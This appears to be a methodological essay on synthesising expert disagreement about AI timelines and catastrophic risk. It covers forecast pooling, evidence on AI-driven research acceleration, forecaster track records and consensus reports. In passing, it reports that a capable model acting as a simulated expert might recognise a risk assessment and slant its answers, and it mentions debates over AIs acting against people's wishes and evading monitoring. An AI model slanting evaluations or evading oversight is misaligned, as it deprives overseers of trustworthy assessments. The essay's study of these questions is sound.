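In the 2023 study of sceptics and people concerned about AI risk, the two groups' final median probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% and 20% respectively. The ordinary average of these is about 10%. Another common rule is to convert the probabilities to odds, multiply them, take the square root (or the *n*th root for *n* people) and convert back. Here the odds are 0.0012 and 0.25, which gives 1.7%.

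| Pooling rule | 0.12% and 20% | 20% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 10.1% | 35% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 33% |

The choice of averaging method hardly matters for Erdil and Kokotajlo's forecasts, but it matters a great deal when one forecast is close to zero. Taking the median gives yet another result. With 11 people on each side and no overlap between the two groups' forecasts, the median of all 22 falls in the gap between them, at about 2.2%, and almost nobody's forecast is near that figure.

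The ordinary average makes sense if you think one of the two groups is right but can't tell which. If there is an even chance that the true risk is 20%, the overall risk is at least 10%, however low the other figure is. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if each group holds part of the evidence, and it handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery multiplies everyone's odds by four, the geometric mean rises to 6.5% whether people update before or after pooling, while the ordinary average rises to 25% if they update first and 31% if they pool first.

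In geopolitical tournaments, researchers have also found that averaging the logarithms of the odds and then pushing the result further from 50% improves accuracy. Each forecaster knows something the others don't, so the group should be more confident than its typical member. This reasoning is doubtful for AI risk, where the experts have mostly read the same arguments.

The geometric mean is too sensitive to very small probabilities. If the sceptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, a difference hardly anyone can judge, the ordinary average would have stayed at 10%, but the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.17%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero. A synthesis that has to give one number should report it under both rules and, if the results differ by a factor of six, present the separate forecasts first.

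Forecasts of dates raise the same problem. For example, three hypothetical experts might forecast a milestone with bell curves that have means of 2028, 2035 and 2050 and standard deviations of 2, 6 and 15 years. If the staff take the median of each percentile, they get the middle expert's own forecast, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2043. If they mix the three curves in equal parts, the 80% range is 2026 to 2058. In their study of economists, Karger and colleagues used medians for the headline figures, because they expected medians to be more accurate, and mixtures when they wanted to show disagreement. They note that mixing well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one.

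Analysts can also publish a pooled curve with the spread of opinion around it, as Adamczewski does for the AI Impacts survey. The median forecast was a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but a quarter of the researchers gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

### How much of the spread is disagreement?

A wide pooled forecast can mean that the experts contradict one another, or that they agree nobody knows. The law of total variance separates the two. Imagine picking an expert at random and then drawing a date at random from that expert's forecast. The variance of the date is

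total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

The three invented experts' variances are 4, 36 and 225, which average 88.3. Their means average 2037.7, and the squared distances of the means from that average are 93.4, 7.1 and 152.1, which average 84.2. Adding the two averages gives a total variance of 172.6, of which 49% is disagreement between the experts.

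Murphy and colleagues found almost the same balance on LEAP. Across the questions that let people state a range, disagreement between experts made up 51% of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. In forecasts of the share of drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI, disagreement made up 59% of the variation for 2030 but 52% for 2040, because each expert's own uncertainty grew faster than the differences between experts.

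These shares depend on how accurately people state their uncertainty. If the three invented experts doubled their standard deviations and kept the same means, disagreement would fall from 49% of the total to 19%. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so the 49% may be too high. A project can still use the split to decide what to do next. Interviews and identifying cruxes should help when disagreement is the larger share, but the money is better spent on measurements when most of the uncertainty is shared.

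In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues extended the method to find out whether economists disagree about AI or about economics. Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that they disagree mainly about AI, and that people who expected the same AI capabilities would expect similar economic outcomes. The survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Respondents gave the probability of each scenario, their overall forecasts, and their forecasts if each scenario came true. In the rapid scenario, AIs surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

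The analysis merged the slow and moderate scenarios, and divided the variance in the economists' forecasts of US growth for 2030 into four parts:

| Source of variance | Uncertainty within each economist | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Only the right-hand column shows disagreement, and nearly all of it is about how a given level of AI would affect growth. The pattern was the same for employment, incomes and inequality. For the share of people in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within scenarios reached 39.7% of the total variance.

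Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. The middle half of them put the probability of slow progress between 17% and 60%. That disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they expect similar growth in every scenario, with medians of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Raising someone's probability of rapid progress from 7% to 20% would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to expected growth. The same change would have a much larger effect for someone who thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth.

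The merged scenario also hides any disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate, but the medians are only 0.6 points apart, so this probably accounts for no more than a percent or two of the variance. Karger and colleagues also point out that two economists may have imagined different AIs when they read "rapid". They think the effect was small, because those who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, expecting faster cognitive progress and slower robotics. LEAP offers some support for the main result, because its panellists gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities in February 2026 but their economic forecasts hardly differed.

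The same design would suit the 2029 case. Staff could ask Erdil and Kokotajlo when companies will fully automate AI research, and then what each expects to follow if it happens in 2027. If their answers to the second question differ more than their answers to the first, better forecasts of automation won't do much to reduce their disagreement.

### Should lasting disagreement give everyone broad timelines?

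In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that readers should respond to lasting expert disagreement with a broad probability distribution over dates, rather than try to work out whether the people with short or long timelines are right. To hold a narrow distribution, you would have to think it very unlikely that some equally informed people see things more clearly than you do, when that happens about half the time.

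He adds that the experts' own forecasts are already broad. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, but that year alone conveys little of his uncertainty, since his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes civilisation dramatically) in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability. Ord therefore advises governments to hedge against early arrival rather than wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't clear until transformative AI is imminent. Slow projects can still be worthwhile. If a book takes five years to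 have an effect and there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value.

This is mostly right for a reader with no special evidence, but it leaves open whose disagreement should count. Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil is a reasonable option, but a different three experts would give a different curve. Where experts are forecasting different events, it is better to settle the definitions before widening any forecast.

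A broad distribution still implies a view about the near term, and people with equally broad distributions can disagree about 2029. Ord's own has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. It gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance within five years, which puts him well on the sceptical side about the near term.

The advice would also backfire if experts followed it before answering a survey. If everyone on a panel moved to the panel's average, the next survey would show perfect agreement although nobody had learned anything, and the staff would have lost the separate judgements behind the average. The staff should ask each expert for two numbers, one based on the expert's own reasoning and one that accounts for other people's views. Strong new evidence ought to narrow a broad curve. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates sharply forward since Ord described Kokotajlo's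 forecast, and a reader who finds its evidence convincing should move as well.

Some planners would rather not pool forecasts. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) list varied crises and ask which government powers would help in each, without estimating how likely any of them is. They cite Britain's official risk register, which ranked an influenza pandemic top from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations didn't anticipate the symptomless spread of COVID-19. In their pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. But they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and did most of the rating themselves, so the ranking is only illustrative. A minister whose experts disagree on a date can still ask which preparations would be worth making under any of their forecasts.

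### Simulated experts

Language models could answer a Delphi questionnaire in minutes, and some researchers already use them as stand-ins for human panellists. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2026 workshop where the 22 specialists were divided about this practice. Few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons, and those who do have little time. Generalist forecasters might fill some of the gap, but nobody knows whether they can judge how much a model would help with one step of a cyberattack. Several studies have found that simulated experts' estimates correlate well with those of human experts or with known answers.

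A high correlation can hide a large error, because a model that put every risk ten times too high would still rank the risks correctly. Jackson and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown the estimates to be accurate in absolute terms, and that the human experts used for comparison disagree among themselves. They also raise the problem of circularity, since the model is assessing the same kind of system as itself. A more capable model might recognise that it was taking part in a risk assessment and slant its answers. Officials may also trust a model's estimate less than an expert's even when it is just as accurate. The paper recommends combining model and expert estimates, and putting simulated experts through the same structured procedures as human ones.

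A finding from economics is more damaging for an expert synthesis. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 language models with a panel of leading economists, using 45,983 individual answers to 885 propositions. The models usually leaned the same way as the economists' consensus but did systematically worse where that consensus broke down. Experts also lack consensus on questions like the one about 2029.

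Running one model thirty times under thirty invented names isn't equivalent to consulting thirty experts, because the answers come from the same training and share the same mistakes. Staff can use simulated panels to find ambiguous wording before real experts see a question, or to draft objections for those experts to consider, but should keep the simulated answers out of the average.

### Comparing the methods

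The costs in this table are rough, and assume a panel of about twenty people.

| Method | Best used for | Cost | What happens to reasons | What happens to dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Rating many items with a large or scattered panel | A few hours per expert, over weeks or months | Experts exchange them anonymously; staff summarise them | Tends to shrink each round; survives if staff publish every round |
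| IDEA | Estimating a few quantities or probabilities | About a day per expert, plus a facilitator | Experts discuss them; someone has to take notes | Keeps equal weight in the average, but one number hides it |
| Cooke's model | Quantities similar to ones with known answers | About a day per expert, plus much staff work on test questions | The formula ignores them | Can dominate or disappear, depending on test scores |
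| Pooling formula alone | A quick summary of existing forecasts | Almost nothing | Lost | Lost, unless the spread appears beside the result |
| Simulated experts | Testing questions and drafting objections | Very low | Plentiful, but no human expert may hold them | Unreliable where real experts disagree |
| Expert synthesis | Explaining why experts disagree and what would change their minds | Months of staff time, plus several hours for each main expert | Recorded with their sources and tested against evidence | Set out in full, with the names of those who hold it |

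## Assembling the evidence and checking track records

A pooled forecast inherits any mistakes in the reasons behind it, so a synthesis also has to check those reasons against evidence. Staff can do this one claim at a time. The example here bears on the second branch of the 2029 argument map: "AI is already speeding up AI research enough to make an explosion before 2029 likely." For each result that bears on the claim, the staff record four things:

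- what the researchers measured, and on which AI models
- what each side predicted before seeing the result
- how much more likely the result is if the claim is true than if it is false
- what would make the result irrelevant

### What the claim says about the present

The claim combines a measurement with a forecast, and even the measurement can mean several things. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much research labour must have sped up to produce this. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so if overall progress doubles in speed while computing power grows as usual, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to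 three times as fast. Improving algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Two people who agree on all the evidence could therefore report a speed-up of 2 or of 10, depending on whether they mean overall progress or research labour.

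Others doubt that AI caused so much of the acceleration. METR attributes 80% of it to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that computing power separately brings AI's share below half. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold acceleration in 2024, when companies began training models to reason and AI agents were too weak to do much research. Anthropic's acceleration could be the same one-off gain a year later. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The next four studies test narrower parts of the claim, and more of their evidence is public.

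### Four studies and how each side reads them

Research taste is the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on the last two. In each run, the model describes an experiment in words, another AI writes the code and runs it, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. It has 40 hours on a single H100 chip to get the best score it can on one of eight tasks, such as choosing training data. Twenty-four human experts followed the same procedure, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard. A model that takes 20 hours to match a score the expert reached in 40 has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

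The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Leading models' multipliers had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing power they used, had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two findings are compatible because progress on a task usually slows as the hours pass. If the expert's score hardly improves in the second half of the task, an only slightly better model can reach the expert's final score at the halfway point and get a multiplier of 2.

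A believer in a software loop would say that this addresses the main objection, that researchers will run short of computing power for experiments. Doubling a researcher's taste, as the study defines it, is worth as much as doubling that computing power. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, since it measures their average run against the best human attempt, and a human run cost about $9,100 while one by Opus 5.5 cost $282. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's settings from August, the share of simulations in which better taste alone sustains a runaway loop rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation and don't offer it as a forecast.

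A sceptic would reply that the tasks are small and easy to score, unlike much of the work at a leading company. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, the multipliers roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. They also had an AI check 540 of the models' final submissions for originality, and it found no component that was missing from the published literature. The human experts' submissions had no such component either, so the tasks may not call for one.

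The evidence from OpenAI is about an earlier stage of AI development, the initial training on a huge body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of the company's models on code kept out of their training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is calculated by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next, then averaging the results. A lower score is better.

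Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If a model typically gave the right next word a 50% chance, a year of progress at the old rate would raise that to about 51%, and a year at the new rate to about 58%.

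Believers note that the break came as AI was taking over more of the companies' research. The best sceptical reading is in *gw's Shortform*, where gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years. On this account, when OpenAI solved the problem, it benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power. Such a catch-up would produce the same bend in the line, but it would soon end. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

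Some also doubt the measure itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the data should increase our confidence that progress is accelerating, but he reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact. He adds that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces and may not have corrected for this. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure leaves out everything models learn later from reinforcement learning. According to an AI-written news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of AI capability don't show the same break. METR's researchers hypothesise that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer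 answers.

The other two studies are about original research, where the sceptics' case is stronger. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. A sceptic would say that a software loop needs the ability to invent such methods. A believer could answer that the test compares a few AI attempts with one of the successes among a great many human attempts, and that most human researchers with the same budget would have failed too.

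In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, and further credit for chips. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

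The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. But the agents' own AI reviewer didn't accept a single draft in fifteen rounds, so bias is unlikely to explain the result.

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the technical problems themselves, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. A believer would emphasise this, because a company can work much faster if AI does the engineering, even if people still make the big decisions. The believer could add that AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem soon afterwards, so they can have original ideas. The sceptic would answer that it is harder to check whether a research direction is worth pursuing than to check a proof, which a computer can do.

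### How much each result should count

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by the ratio gives the new odds.

Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions before running the experiment, which makes it a good example. The median collaborator gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that the reviewers would at least weakly accept. Suppose someone thinks the claim about research speed is as likely to be true as false, and would give the agents a 45% chance if it is true and a 15% chance if it is false, which average 30%. A rejection then has a probability of 55% if the claim is true and 85% if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.85, or 0.65. The person's odds that the claim is true fall from 1 to 0.65, which is a probability of 39%. An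 acceptance would have had a likelihood ratio of 3 and raised the probability to 75%, a larger change because the person already expected a rejection.

The table's ratios for a believer and a sceptic are invented, and a project would replace them with the experts' own. The two results from Kirgis and colleagues have separate rows because they point in opposite directions.

| Result | Predictions on record | Believer's ratio | Sceptic's ratio | What would make it irrelevant |
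|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chooses experiments more efficiently than experts (Jaffe and Sherburn) | None | 3 | 1.2 | Skill on one chip doesn't carry over to large experiments |
| Log-perplexity falls seven times faster (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham) | None | 2 | 1 | Data on computing power show that it was a catch-up |
| AI achieves 15% of a human method's gain (Owen and Bye) | None | 0.9 | 0.5 | A newer model invents an equally good method it has never seen |
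| Reviewers reject both AI papers (Kirgis and colleagues) | 30% chance of acceptance | 0.8 | 0.65 | People keep choosing the research directions, and progress speeds up anyway |
| Agents do all the engineering (Kirgis and colleagues) | Most expected failure | 1.5 | 1.1 | Engineering turns out not to limit the pace of research |

If both people started at 50% and simply multiplied their ratios, the believer would end at 87% and the sceptic at 30%, so the same evidence would have moved them apart. The table is still useful because it shows where they differ most, which here is on TasteVal. They should first discuss whether TasteVal's tasks resemble the work inside a company.

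"None" in the second column is a weakness, because anyone who gives a ratio for TasteVal today already knows the result and will tend to remember having expected it. For the next round of each study, staff should get Erdil's and Kokotajlo's predictions before the results appear.

Simple multiplication is also wrong here because the results aren't independent. If the person in the example treated the two rejected papers as separate pieces of evidence, they would multiply by 0.65 twice and end at about 30%. But the same model wrote both papers, so a second rejection is hardly surprising after the first. Suppose they put the chance of that second rejection at 90% if the claim is true and 97% if it is false. The second ratio is then only 0.93, and they end at about 38%, barely below the 39% they reached after the first rejection.

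The same problem of dependence affects the whole table. Owen and Bye also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so both studies of original research may reflect the same weakness, which newer models may or may not share. Better initial training could account for both the fall in log-perplexity and some of the improvement in choosing experiments. Opinions can be dependent too. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both became more confident of short timelines after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the assessment. For each new item, staff should ask the expert, "Given everything above it in the table, how surprising is this?"

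The choice of items matters as much as the ratios, so each side should nominate some. A sceptic would probably add *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares benchmark trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the trends imply that AIs can complete tasks 33 times as long as those they complete in OpenAI's own work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Leaving this item out would bias the table towards the believer's side.

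### Who has been right so far?

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall in the 2022 persuasion tournament, according to results the Forecasting Research Institute published in September 2025. Their track records therefore give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, although the two medians differed by a factor of eight.

The overall result also doesn't show that the two groups differed on AI. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, so both groups' forecasts were far too low, but the superforecasters were further off.

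Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the following 18 months. Todd is on the LEAP panel and scored his own forecasts along with other people's.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
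| Todd | AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | September 2026 |

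According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the advances they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

Some of this pattern comes from when Todd scored the forecasts and which ones he scored. He wrote in October, and many of the questions had a deadline at the end of December. A forecast that is too low is proved wrong as soon as AI passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Scoring early therefore makes forecasters as a group look more cautious than they were. The one forecast that Todd thinks may prove too high, his own figure of $225 billion for AI revenue, was still open. Benchmark scores also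 tend to rise together, so someone who was wrong about three of them may have made only one mistake. A company leader's remark on a podcast isn't a forecast with a date and a probability, so the scorer has to decide what it meant and whether to include it.

The mix of questions can reverse a ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI expert has an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.20 on AI questions and 0.25 on everything else, while a superforecaster has 0.30 and 0.20. If 10 of 38 questions are about AI, the superforecaster ranks higher, with an overall score of 0.226 against 0.237. If half of them are, the expert ranks higher, with 0.225 against 0.250. The staff should recalculate a ranking for the questions closest to the one in dispute before using it in a synthesis.

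### From short-range accuracy to long-range risk

There is some support for the argument that people with good track records on near-term forecasts deserve more trust about the distant future. Good forecasters look for precedents, change their minds in small steps and know how much they don't know, and those habits should help with any question. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint, provides evidence that calibration can extend across many subjects. It covers about a million prediction-market contracts from four platforms, on twelve subjects and over periods from hours to years, and the market prices were highly calibrated.

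This shows that crowds of traders can produce trustworthy probabilities for questions that will have clear answers within a few years. It is weaker evidence about AI, because good calibration overall can hide poor calibration on one subject. If 98% of the contracts priced at 20% came true 20% of the time, and the remaining 2% were about AI and came true 60% of the time, the overall figure would be 20.8%. Nobody would notice the problem without checking the AI contracts separately. The study covers market prices, so it can't show which individuals to trust.

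Extinction forecasts are even harder to check, because the probabilities in dispute are small and there are no repeated trials. If the risk per century were 3% or 0.38%, the tournament's two medians, the probability of surviving one century would be 97% or 99.62%. Surviving a century would therefore favour the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03, and it would take about 112 independent centuries of survival to favour it by 20 to 1. Forecasters who are only asked about likelier events get no feedback on whether their 0.38% should have been 3%.

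Long-range risk also depends on different facts than short-range forecasts do. Someone can be right about how fast benchmark scores will rise but wrong about whether companies will be able to control the resulting AIs, or how governments will respond. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* says that one aim of the tournament was to test whether short-range accuracy correlates with particular views on existential risk. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether accurate forecasters hold those views because of their skill or because they all read the same things.

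A record of forecasting AI progress is more relevant to the 2029 question, since someone who keeps underestimating next year's models probably misunderstands what drives progress. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts, though that figure comes from Kokotajlo's own group.

Kokotajlo and Erdil devised a test in 2023, in which Kokotajlo thought that AI assistants could probably do the work of machine-learning engineers within four years. By October 2026, the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study were describing their experiments in words while an AI wrote and ran all the code. Kokotajlo's prediction seems to have been met a year before its deadline, but he may have had larger experiments in mind, so he and Erdil should judge the result themselves. It should count in his favour on how soon AI research becomes automatic.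 It is much weaker evidence about whether progress would then continue through many orders of magnitude, which Erdil doubts.

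## Writing down agreement, dissent and confidence

Erdil and Kokotajlo could accept every row of an evidence table and still refuse to sign the same conclusion. The staff can then write either a joint text, whose wording all contributors endorse or at least tolerate, or an attributed text, which records who holds each position without requiring anyone to endorse another's. The best-known joint texts come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which published its first assessment of climate science for governments in 1990.

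### How the climate panel writes a joint text

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the panel's elected bureau chooses authors from among them. The authors write a first draft for other experts to review. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft, and review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments.

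In the last stage, government delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can reject wording that the chapters don't support. The delegates accept the much longer chapters as a whole, without editing them.

A text with hundreds of authors also needs a common vocabulary for uncertainty. In the IPCC's fourth assessment, the three working groups favoured different scales, and one used only words. For the fifth, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out two scales for all three groups.

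The first scale, confidence, measures how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) also lists a recommendation that lead authors give a "traceable account", so that readers can see how they reached each rating.

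The second scale, likelihood, puts probabilities into words for findings that the authors can quantify. The last column of the table applies it to forecasts from earlier sections.

| Term | Probability | Forecasts that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | |
| Very likely | 90–100% | |
| Likely | 66–100% | |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Kokotajlo on the 2029 question, if he is only a little above 50% |
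| Unlikely | 0–33% | Erdil on the 2029 question (20%); concerned participants on existential catastrophe by 2100 (20%) |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | AI experts in the 2022 tournament on extinction by 2100 (3%) |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Superforecasters in the same tournament (0.38%) |

Likelihood and confidence have separate scales because a well-founded probability can be low. Anyone can say with very high confidence that a fair die is unlikely to show a six. Erdil's 20% is in the same likelihood band, but there is far less evidence behind it.

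An AI project could adopt the confidence scale almost unchanged. The likelihood terms are less suitable, because most of the argument about catastrophe is over small probabilities of enormous harm. A minister who reads that AI experts consider an existential catastrophe "unlikely" might be reassured, although the term covers a one-in-five chance. At the bottom of the scale, 0.9% and 0.0009% get the same label. A synthesis should therefore give numerical probabilities, whether or not it also uses the terms.

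### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

The closest equivalent for AI, the *International AI Safety Report*, has a looser procedure. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific assessment. Britain then commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's page on the report.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and outside specialists reviewed early drafts of the sections on their subjects. The full draft then went to senior advisers, representatives of industry and civil society, and an advisory panel. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member of the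 panel. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, where companies develop most frontier AI.

These reviewers have no veto, unlike the IPCC's delegates. The writers consider the comments and use them where they think it appropriate. They make no specific policy recommendations, and a disclaimer states that the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any other contributor or any government.

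This freedom may help bring in people who would never sign the same statement. The writing group includes Davidson, who models software-driven intelligence explosions, and Sayash Kapoor, a prominent critic of extinction forecasts. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because of its questions, is a senior adviser. But because the text doesn't commit any of them to its claims, it is also weak evidence of what each of them thinks.

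On timelines, the 2026 edition presents four OECD scenarios for 2030. In the first, progress stalls and AIs still need a lot of human support. In the second, they become useful assistants, and in the third, expert collaborators that can complete many month-long digital tasks. In the fourth, they match or surpass people at cognitive work, partly because AI contributes increasingly to its own development. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible, give none a probability, and report "little expert consensus" on which is most likely.

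They do give numbers for the pilot study on whether six years of progress could happen in two years, and add that forecasters' estimates "increased to 18%" if AIs outperform human researchers on month-long projects. They don't say which forecasters, but presumably they mean the superforecasters, since the AI specialists were already at 20%.

The passage on loss of control follows a similar pattern. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others reply that AIs will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: what future AIs will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, and where people will deploy them. These questions are a good start on a list of cruxes, but the passage identifies the people on each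 side only by reference number. Readers can't tell how many experts "some" refers to, and can't easily check those experts' interests or whether they have changed their minds.

### Do joint texts lose what matters?

Critics often say that consensus texts drift towards whatever nobody objects to. This could easily happen under the IPCC's rules, because a delegate who dislikes a sentence can hold out until the others soften or drop it. At a session in Berlin in 2014, delegates removed from one summary the figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the figures stayed in the full report.

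The AI report is not subject to a veto, but a broad enough claim can have a similar result. The report concludes that progress by 2030 could plausibly range from stagnation to AIs that exceed human cognitive performance. Erdil, Kokotajlo and almost everyone else could have accepted that in February 2026, because it excludes so little. By the autumn, progress had already ruled out the scenario in which abilities stay largely where they were in 2025.

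Consensus can also come late. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and a scientific consensus took about eighty more years to form, by Cotra's rough count in *Science and speculation* (2026).

The usual reply is that statements that survive such a process are hard to dismiss, because a government that has approved a sentence word by word can't easily call it alarmist a year later. Cotra similarly argues that in science generally, people will never agree on their starting assumptions but can agree on facts when the evidence is strong enough to outweigh those assumptions. The Arrhenius example is also selective, since people have mostly forgotten the bold early predictions that turned out wrong.

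Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the question. A joint text works well for claims such as "AI agents can run hundreds of machine-learning experiments with little help". On the 2029 question, it would contain little more than a statement that experts disagree. The staff could therefore write a short joint statement for both men to sign, and attribute every other claim to whoever made it.

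Attribution has its own drawbacks. People may find it harder to change a position that has their name on it, and some company employees can speak only anonymously. Listing two names side by side can also make the whole field look evenly split. The staff preparing the synthesis can reduce these problems by dating every position, allowing entries such as "a researcher at an AI company", and explaining why they chose these people.

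### Should a synthesis publish probabilities?

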